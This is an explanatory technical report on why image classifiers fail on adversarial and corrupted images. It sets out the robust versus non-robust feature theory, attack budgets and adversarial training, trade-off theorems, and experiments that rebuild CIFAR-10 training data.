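# Robust and non-robust features as explanations of why image models fail on adversarial and corrupted images

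## Two ways image models fail, and the explanation in question

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "panda" or "truck", to a picture. The picture is stored as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score for every label on a fixed list, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels that people gave to a large set of example pictures. Good classifiers are very accurate on new pictures of the same kind, but they also make mistakes that people rarely make. Since 2019, one influential account has attributed those mistakes to the kinds of pattern, or features, in the training data.

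Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and ship. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds. Training on CIFAR-10 takes little compute, so researchers tend to try ideas there first.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They fooled GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by shifting the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence,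 according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture. A person sees no difference between the two. Such images also transfer, meaning that one made to fool a particular network often fools others with a different design or different training pictures.

The other failure is caused by corruptions, which are changes such as noise, blur, fog or compression that nobody chose in order to fool a particular model. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested a standard model on CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog at five strengths. A standard model is one trained only to be accurate on unaltered images. It labelled 96.06% of the foggy images correctly at the lightest strength and 90.72% at the fourth, but only 74.29% at the heaviest.

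The fog comes from a standard set of corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) designed for ImageNet and also adapted to CIFAR-10 in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The set has 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts). A separate score, the mean corruption error, summarises a model's results on all of them. The paper's most important distinction for this report is between corruption robustness, which is a model's average performance over changes chosen without regard to the model, and adversarial robustness, which is its performance under the worst small change that anyone can find for that particular model.

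### Attacks within a budget

"Worst small change" means nothing until someone fixes what counts as small. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, and two ways of measuring the change are common. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to all the numbers in the image, then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

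The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change every value by a little over 2 steps, or change a single value by half its range. Results under one norm therefore do not convert into results under the other.

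Goodfellow and colleagues justified the $\ell_\infty$ norm by the limited precision of cameras and image files, arguing that a classifier should not react to differences too small for the storage format to record. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) called this reasonable but arbitrary, because a change's visibility also depends on how many pixels it alters. Neither norm models human vision, so "robust" always means robust to a chosen set of changes.

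The usual way to find an attack within the budget is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. The method needs the model's loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a model with weights $\theta$ gives a poor answer for image $x$ with correct label $y$. Training changes the weights to make the loss small; the attack leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to make it large. It begins at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

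$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. Then the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original. In training their CIFAR-10 model, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget $\varepsilon$ of 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale), so without the projection a value could move 14 units and exceed the budget. The older "fast gradient sign" attack, which produced the gibbon, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

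Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when an attacker has changed them within a stated budget. Any measured value is an upper limit, because a better attack might lower it. One CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty. Somewhat reassuringly, for the images they examined, 100,000 random starting points led to nearly the same final loss. Current practice is to run AutoAttack, a set of attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as the most widely trusted test. The customary $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and, as in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 4/255 on ImageNet. Ten CIFAR-10 models that *Auto-ART* (2026)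 took from a public leaderboard had robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69%.

Those models owe their robustness to some form of adversarial training, which replaces the clean training images with worst-case perturbed ones. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

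the average of the highest loss that a permitted change can cause. In practice the trainer attacks each batch of images with projected gradient descent, updates the weights on the attacked versions, and starts again with the next batch.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 model had 95.25% accuracy on clean images, 4.49% under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 and 0.0% under a budget of 0.5. An adversarially trained model reached 90.83%, 82.48% and 70.90% on the same three tests. The more robust model was therefore about 4.4 points less accurate on clean images, and a good explanation of adversarial examples should address that loss.

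### Low and high frequencies

Much of the evidence on corruptions describes images by frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing and direction, and records how strongly each pattern is present. Adding the patterns back together in those strengths restores the image exactly. Widely spaced stripes are the low frequencies, which carry gradual changes across the image, such as the brightness of the sky or the rough outline of an animal. Closely spaced stripes are the high frequencies, which carry fur, grain and the sharpness of edges. Low frequencies account for most of the strength in natural photographs.

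A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and removes the rest. Yin and colleagues lay out the strengths of the frequencies on a grid with the lowest at the centre, set everything outside a central square to zero, and transform the grid back into an image. For a CIFAR-10 image, a square 15 units wide keeps 225 of the 1,024 entries in each colour channel. The filtered image looks blurred because it keeps its broad shapes and colours but loses fine texture. A high-pass filter removes the low frequencies instead and leaves a faint picture of edges and grain.

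### The feature explanation and its older rivals

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that standard training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the correct label. These patterns include non-robust features, which are real regularities in the data that a small change to the image can erase or reverse. In their account, an adversarial perturbation reverses these features but leaves intact the ones people rely on, so it changes the model's answer but not a person's.

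On this view, the perturbation that makes a model mistake the panda for a gibbon contains a real pattern that goes with gibbons in the training photographs, though a person wouldn't notice it. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, because two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same fragile patterns. The formal definitions use correlations with the label to make "predicts" and "small change" exact. Ilyas and colleagues did not say that every adversarial example arises this way, and they accepted that there may be other causes too.

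Their work was also about attacks. Extending the idea to fog or blur requires a further assumption, that changes not aimed at the model happen to destroy the same fragile patterns. Yin and colleagues thought something like this was likely. They wrote that perhaps the simplest explanation for poor robustness is that there is no reason for models to be robust when brittle statistics already predict the label so well.

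One older explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is local linearity, the tendency of a network's output near any given image to behave like a weighted sum of the pixel values. In a sum with weights $w$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $w\cdot\delta$. An attacker who moves each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, this is about 96 times the average weight size, although each input changes by only about 3% of its range. The one-step attack follows directly from this reasoning, and its success was their main evidence.

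Tanay and Griffin answered that the undisturbed sum $w\cdot x$ also grows with $n$, so the ratio stays the same. They enlarged pictures of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. The perturbations needed to fool it were about as visible in the large pictures as in the small ones. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the premise that networks behave linearly around an image. It found that an image and its one-step adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends on the path between them than in a random direction. A linear approximation is evidently good enough to find attacks, but this does not show that linearity causes them.

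A second explanation starts from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where even a tiny set of errors can lie close to almost every point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They also proved that for any classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an accuracy of 99%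 in 500 dimensions, this gives roughly 0.10.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reviews a family of such theorems, each of which makes assumptions about how the data are distributed. Real images do not lie evenly on a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the geometry is probably not a sufficient explanation by itself. Ilyas and colleagues add that adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on real images, which is hard to explain if the barrier applies to all classifiers.

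The third candidate explanation is overfitting. Tanay and Griffin observed that real images fill only a thin sheet of the space of possible pixel grids. A boundary between two classes can separate the images on the sheet correctly but tilt so close to them that a short step off the sheet crosses it. In their experiments with linear classifiers, the tilt was strongest when they did little to stop the model from fitting accidents of its training set. But Ilyas and colleagues found that models can learn from perturbations how to classify new images, which overfitting alone would not explain.

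None of these ideas has been fully abandoned. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists boundary geometry, local linearity and non-robust features together. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call the feature theory widely accepted but argue that it overlooks attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to one trained model. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that robust models do more than ignore certain features, because the whole set of inputs they assign to a class has far fewer dimensions than in non-robust models.

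The feature explanation therefore needs evidence, and three questions about it can be tested. Do non-robust features exist in real image collections, and do they cause adversarial examples? Do they also explain why models lose accuracy on images with noise, blur or fog? Can researchers measure how heavily a given model relies on them?

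## Theory: how a predictive feature can be fragile

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number. The number might measure how furry the image looks, or a property that has no name. Their formal model has two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. They shift and scale every feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. Without the scaling, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times more informative.

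A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if its average agreement with the label is at least $\rho$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if a correlation of at least $\gamma$ remains after the worst change an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to the image $x$, and the infimum is the lowest value they can produce. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$. An attacker can push its correlation below zero, so that on average it points to the wrong class. Robustness depends on $\Delta$, so a feature may be robust at one perturbation budget and non-robust at a larger one.

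Standard training ignores this distinction. The classifier in the model adds up weighted features and takes the sign of the total, and its simplest loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big]\;=\;-\,b\,\mathbb{E}[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,].$$

Each feature affects the loss only through its usefulness. If two features are equally useful, the same weight on either one lowers the loss by the same amount, even if a change of one brightness step would reverse one of them. Practical losses are more complicated, but they contain no $\delta$ either. In the adversarial loss, for a rule with one feature and a positive weight $w$, the last term becomes $-w\,\mathbb{E}[\inf_\delta y f(x+\delta)]$, so weight on a non-robust feature increases the loss.

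### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose that an image consists of two independent numbers. The first has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1. The second has mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 0.1, so its signal is smaller but much less noisy. If the noise is normally distributed, predicting $y$ from the sign of one number has accuracy $\Phi(\text{mean}/\text{standard deviation})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The accuracy is $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$ for the first number and $\Phi(3)=99.9\%$ for the second.

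The most accurate linear rule weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and $0.3/0.01=30$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{10})$, or 99.9%, and the first coordinate contributes almost nothing.

Suppose an attacker can move the point by a Euclidean distance of 0.5. An attack on the first coordinate lowers its mean from 1 to 0.5, still on the correct side of zero, and accuracy drops to 69.1%. An attack on the second coordinate lowers its mean from 0.3 to −0.2, two standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to 2.3%. For the combined rule, the average score is 10 with a standard deviation of 3.16. The attack lowers the average by $0.5\sqrt{1^2+30^2}\approx 15$, to about −5, and accuracy drops to about 5.7%.

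| Rule | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 alone | 1, 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Coordinate 2 alone | 0, 1 | 99.9% | 2.3% |
| Most accurate on clean data | 1, 30 | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| Most accurate under attack | 1, 0.73 | 88.8% | 72.5% |

With both coordinates scaled to variance one, the attack reduces the usefulness of the first from 0.71 to 0.35 and of the second from 0.95 to −0.63. By the definitions, the first is therefore a robust feature and the second is a useful, non-robust one.

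The linear rule in the last row of the table is the best possible against this attack, but it loses about 11 points of clean accuracy. It still gives the fragile coordinate some weight, which shows that a robust model need not discard its non-robust features completely. The attacker has to divide a single budget between the two coordinates, so a small weight on the fragile one adds more information than risk.

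### The two-Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues analyse the same kind of problem in any number of dimensions. The images of each class form a Gaussian cloud, centred at $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$ that describes how widely the data spread in each direction. The learner fits a mean and a covariance by maximum likelihood and classifies by the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The fitted covariance defines the Mahalanobis distance, which measures steps in units of the data's spread. In the worked example, a step of 0.1 is a full standard deviation along the second coordinate but a tenth of one along the first, although both steps use the same amount of the attacker's budget.

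Their first theorem ties vulnerability to this mismatch. It replaces the fixed budget with a penalty, at rate $C$, on the size of the change. If the data have variances $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ in their $d$ directions, the attack raises the loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i-1}\Big)^2-d.$$

For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, that is, when the data's metric and the attacker's agree up to scale. With $C=200$, the wide coordinate of the example contributes 0.01 to the sum and the narrow one contributes 3. If both had the same variance and the total stayed at 1.01, the sum would be about 0.04. The formula doesn't contain $\mu$, so it counts every narrow direction as a vulnerability, whether or not the classes differ along it. This is because the loss measures how well the model fits the cloud, not how often it picks the wrong label.

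The second theorem describes what robust training learns. The mean stays the same, but the covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which corresponds to ordinary Euclidean distance, and $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. The result blends the data's metric with the attacker's. For the worked example at a budget of 0.5, the learned variances are about 1.46 and 0.31 instead of 1 and 0.01, so the second coordinate's weight falls from 30 times the first's to 1.4 times. The model behaves as if the narrow coordinate were much noisier than it is. (The proof limits the attacker's average squared change, not each individual change. The difference disappears as the number of dimensions grows.)

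The third theorem concerns the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its score rises fastest. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the gradients of robust models, drawn as pictures, match what people see in an image better than those of standard models. In the Gaussian model, robust training can bring the gradient closer to the line between the class centres, if we compare the worst cases over all possible means. In the worked example, the angle between the gradient and this line shrinks from 71 to 38 degrees.

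### A definition that admits too much

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for non-robust features in the simplest place, among linear functions of the pixels. For a linear feature with coefficients $a$, usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The numerator $\|a\|_*$ measures how far an attack of size one can move the raw feature, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation. A feature is fragile if it varies little across the data compared with how far an attack can move it.

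Goh applied the formula to CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs, using directions of variation that are independent of one another. Directions with high spatial frequency were less robust and less useful. No single direction was clearly both useful and fragile, so he built such features in two ways.

One way to construct a fragile but predictive feature is to take all the directions below a threshold of robustness, give each the sign of its correlation with the label, and add them up. Each direction barely predicts the label alone, but together they predict it, and an attacker can shift them all at once. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

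The other was to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. An example is the sum of the first coordinate of the worked example and 100 times a third number, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 and is unrelated to the label. The sign of the sum matches the label 76% of the time. An attack of size 0.5 on the third number moves the sum by 50, which is far larger than the signal. The sum is therefore a useful, non-robust feature, although all its predictive power comes from the robust part.

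Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point but replied that their experiments are stricter than their definition. They argued that an attack on such a mixture would change only the useless part, so a network trained to associate attacked images with the attack's target class would learn nothing that helps on ordinary images. In their experiments on rebuilt training data, networks did learn something that helps.

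The definition's weakness extends beyond Goh's mixture. Any function of the image counts as a feature, including a classifier's own output. If the classes are balanced and a two-class model is accurate on clean images but wrong on more than half of the attacked ones, its output is by definition a useful, non-robust feature. Saying only that fragile models use non-robust features is therefore close to a tautology. It becomes a substantive claim only if the fragile pattern exists in the data independently of the model that uses it.

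### Do the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness?

A learner may not be able to avoid fragile features. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) distinguishes several reasons why known methods might fail to produce a robust classifier. There may be no such classifier, or finding one may take too much data or too much computation.

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case in which no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate. One feature equals the label $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. But an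 attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta=0.06$ can move all the means to $-\eta y$, and the sign of the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

They proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ against this attacker. For $p=0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$, so clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. This happens because an attacked example of one class looks exactly like a rare clean example of the other class whose strong feature has the wrong sign. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier has to get most of those rare examples right by relying on the weak features, and it then gets the attacked examples wrong. More data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

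Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image collections are not like this. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

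They then proved that separated classes always allow a perfect robust classifier. If any two points from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, the classifier can compute $f_i(x)$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of class $i$ divided by $r$, and choose the class with the smallest value. For a clean image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. An attack of size $r$ changes each score by at most 1, so the correct class scores at most 1, which is still no higher than any other class.

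The proof is sound, but it requires separation between all possible images of different classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only the images in the collections, so their measurements don't show that this condition holds. Data from the construction of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier can be both robust and 99% accurate on it. With 10,000 noisy weak features, two random points almost certainly differ by more than 2 in at least one feature, while the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06. The classes therefore look far apart in any sample of realistic size. The better argument against an unavoidable trade-off is that people seem to recognise most photographs accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use brittle features that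 people ignore.

Ilyas and colleagues also describe a two-dimensional case with no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Many boundaries separate the classes perfectly, but training with any standard loss leads to a fragile one. Robust training finds a boundary that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Non-robust features can therefore cause fragility even when a model could be both accurate and robust.

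Another reply is that the trade-off arises because the classifiers are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, attribute this idea to Preetum Nakkiran and prove a counterpart to it. If the classifier can take any shape, adversarial training moves the boundary away from the most accurate one by at most order $\varepsilon$ when that boundary is smooth, or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when it has corners. Morris and colleagues keep the data fixed and let the budget shrink, whereas the bound of Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier but only at budgets of $2\eta$ or more, so the two results are compatible.

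Their result for finite data is less encouraging. The number of examples must grow like $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where $C$ is between 1.5 and 3 and $d$ is the number of dimensions. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at a budget of 8/255, that expression has thousands of digits. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to the amount of data needed. It describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm learns a perfectly accurate one by finding that the label is the sign of a single coordinate. Learning a robust classifier still takes exponentially many examples. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* concludes instead that relatively few examples are enough if a robust classifier exists, but it makes stronger assumptions about the distribution.

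Results from Yang and colleagues fit the view that robustness is hard to learn from limited data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 93.5% robust accuracy on the training images but 43.5% on the test images. They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Adding it to TRADES, a related method, raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy. Adding it to plain adversarial training did not improve robust accuracy.

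In practice, robust models still tend to be less accurate than standard models on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models from a public leaderboard with standard models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models scored 3.5 to 17.5 points lower on clean images on average, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget, and only two beat their counterparts, by 0.4 points each. These results are consistent with a limit in the data, but also with training methods that are not yet good enough.

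### Why training can settle on fragile features

Several theorems show that ordinary training can end at a fragile solution even when a robust one exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The trained networks are vulnerable even on their own training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to data in well-separated clusters and shows that the same tendency of training that makes such networks accurate on new data also makes them fragile.

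Robustness also depends on the choice of network. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replaced the ReLU activation function with a polynomial version and proved that training on clustered data then gives an accurate and robust network. Because changing the activation function removes the problem, a fragile pattern in the data alone is unlikely to explain it.

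Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, built the distinction between robust and non-robust features into a theory of training. Their artificial images consist of patches, each with random noise added. A few patches contain a strong signal $\alpha u_y$, where $u_y$ is the robust feature of class $y$. The others contain a weak signal $\beta v_y$, where $v_y$ is its non-robust feature. The strong patches represent features such as a cat's ears, and the weak ones represent faint texture that looks like noise to a person. The attacker's budget is about the size of $\beta$, which is enough to replace one class's weak signal with another's but not enough to erase a strong signal.

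A network that uses only the $u$ features classifies these data almost perfectly and is robust. One that uses only the $v$ features is just as accurate and not robust at all. Which of them training finds depends on an early race. Let $A$ and $B$ be the weights that one filter of a two-layer network gives to the robust and the non-robust feature of a class. Near the start of training they grow roughly as

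$$A_{t+1}\approx A_t+c\,A_t^2\sum\alpha^3,\qquad B_{t+1}\approx B_t+c\,B_t^2\sum\beta^3,$$

where the sums run over the strong and the weak patches, and $c$ is a small constant. Growth feeds on itself, so the feature with the larger sum pulls ahead quickly. Li and Li assume that weak patches are numerous enough for their sum to be much larger. Once the non-robust features classify the training images correctly, the loss is almost flat, and the robust features stop growing while their weights are still tiny.

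Adversarial training starts the same way. But when the weights on the weak features become large, the attack begins to cancel those features and the weights stop growing. The strong patches lose only a fraction of their signal, so their weights continue to grow and eventually dominate. In a simulation with one strong patch ($\alpha=2$) and fifteen weak ones ($\beta=1$), the sums are 8 for the strong patch and 15 for the weak ones. The adversarially trained network had no robust accuracy until about epoch 150, when the robust features began to dominate.

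The assumption about the number of weak patches is hard to meet. If the strong signal is ten times the weak one, the theory needs far more than 1,000 (ten cubed) weak patches for every strong one, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixel positions. The proof also covers only two-layer networks and one-step attacks. Other researchers have nonetheless extended this type of analysis. For example, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines why a network trained on the outputs of a highly robust network can fail to become robust itself.

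*Feature Purification* (2020) offers a rival account in which robust and non-robust features are not separate. Clean training already finds most of each robust feature but adds a small contribution from many unrelated directions. These additions do little harm on clean data, but an attacker can exploit all of them together. Adversarial training removes them and leaves the rest, without discovering new features or discarding old ones. This resembles Goh's second example, where the fragile part predicts nothing. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found a result closer to Li and Li's in a small network that packs more features into its internal representation than it has dimensions (superposition). Of 100 features, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. However, the network's task was to reconstruct its input, so "non-robust" meant only that a feature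 was faint, not that it predicted a label.

### From toy data to photographs

In each of these models, the researcher chooses what the data contain. The theorems prove that weak, predictive patterns are enough to make an accurate classifier fragile, but they cannot show whether real photographs contain such patterns or how much of a real network's accuracy comes from them.

A few experiments partly test the theory on real images. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier from standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust classifier ignored pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. Restricting standard training to the well-correlated pixels produced a robust classifier without adversarial training. Adding the weaker pixels back raised accuracy and lowered robustness,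 as the theory predicts. But digits are simple enough for a linear classifier to work, unlike most photographs.

Li and Li tested deep networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They found that standard training mostly taught the networks non-robust features and that adversarial training shifted them towards robust ones. However, they separated the two kinds of feature using images reconstructed from the internal representations of a standard network and of an adversarially trained one. "Non-robust" therefore meant "what a standard network represents", which makes the finding about standard training partly circular.

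The theorems also cover only attacks, and their reasoning does not apply to random corruption. In the example with 10,000 weak features, an attacker defeats the average by moving every feature 0.06 in the harmful direction. If changes of the same size have random signs, they almost cancel out, and accuracy stays at 99.9%. Cutting it to 84% would take random noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 on every feature, 47 times the size of the attacker's change. Smaller changes would do damage only if they happened to shift the weak features in the harmful direction.

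## Experiments that rebuild the training data

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain fragile patterns that predict their labels. They built new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set in which only certain features still matched the labels, trained an ordinary network on each version, and tested it on the original test images. A pattern that exists only in the altered pictures doesn't help on that test, so a network that does well must have learned something that also predicts the labels of ordinary photographs.

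The researchers built four such sets. They also repeated the work on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts about a fifth of the ImageNet classes into nine broad groups such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". They used this smaller dataset because training robust models on all 1,000 classes was too hard and took too much computation.

| Training set | What a person sees | Label | Features that predict the label |
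|---|---|---|---|
| Robust set | Something like the labelled class | Class of the image it imitates | Those that an adversarially trained model uses |
| Non-robust set | An unrelated image | Class of the image it imitates | Those that a standard model uses |
| Random relabelling | The original image | A class chosen at random | Non-robust features that an attack has added, plus faint robust cues |
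| Fixed relabelling | The original image | The next class on the list | The added non-robust features, and robust features that now go with the wrong class |

### Imitating what a model uses

The robust and non-robust sets both depend on a trained network. The second-to-last layer of a network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, $g(x)$, and the last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of them, so these numbers are the features the model uses. For the robust set, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, and processed each training image $x$ as follows.

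1. Pick another training image $x_0$ at random, whatever its label.
2. Starting from $x_0$, change the pixels by gradient descent to solve $\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$, so that the network's internal numbers come as close as possible to those for $x$. On CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps of length 0.1.
3. Store the result $x_r$ with the label of $x$.

Suppose $x$ shows a frog and the starting picture $x_0$ shows a truck. The finished picture produces nearly the same activations in the robust network as the frog picture, and its label is "frog". Features that the robust network ignores should keep roughly the values they had in the truck picture. Since the starting pictures are random, these leftover values are unrelated to the labels across the whole set, and only the features that the robust network uses still predict the labels. This assumes that the descent does not change the other features,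 which nobody can check for every possible function of an image.

The non-robust set comes from the same procedure, but with a standard network instead of the robust one. Its pictures mostly still look like their starting images, so a person might see a truck labelled "frog".

The next table gives percent accuracies on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The 2019 figures are from Ilyas and colleagues, who attacked with $\ell_2$ budgets. The 2026 figures are from a replication by Crawford and colleagues, who used $\ell_\infty$ budgets, so the two sets of robust accuracies are not directly comparable.

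| Training | 2019, clean | 2019, $\ell_2$ 0.25 | 2019, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 2026, clean | 2026, $\ell_\infty$ 3/255 | 2026, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |
| Standard, robust set | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

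The last two rows differ only in the training data. Standard training on the robust set produced a model that resisted nearly half of the attacks at the smaller $\ell_2$ budget, while the same training on the non-robust set produced good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Other network designs gave the same results, so the images do not simply encode the weights of one ResNet-50. When the images were built starting from random noise instead of a photograph, training on the robust set gave nearly the same clean accuracy (84.10%) and raised robust accuracy at budget 0.5 to 29.40%. Clean accuracy after training on the non-robust set fell to 45.60%, possibly because those images look so unlike photographs.

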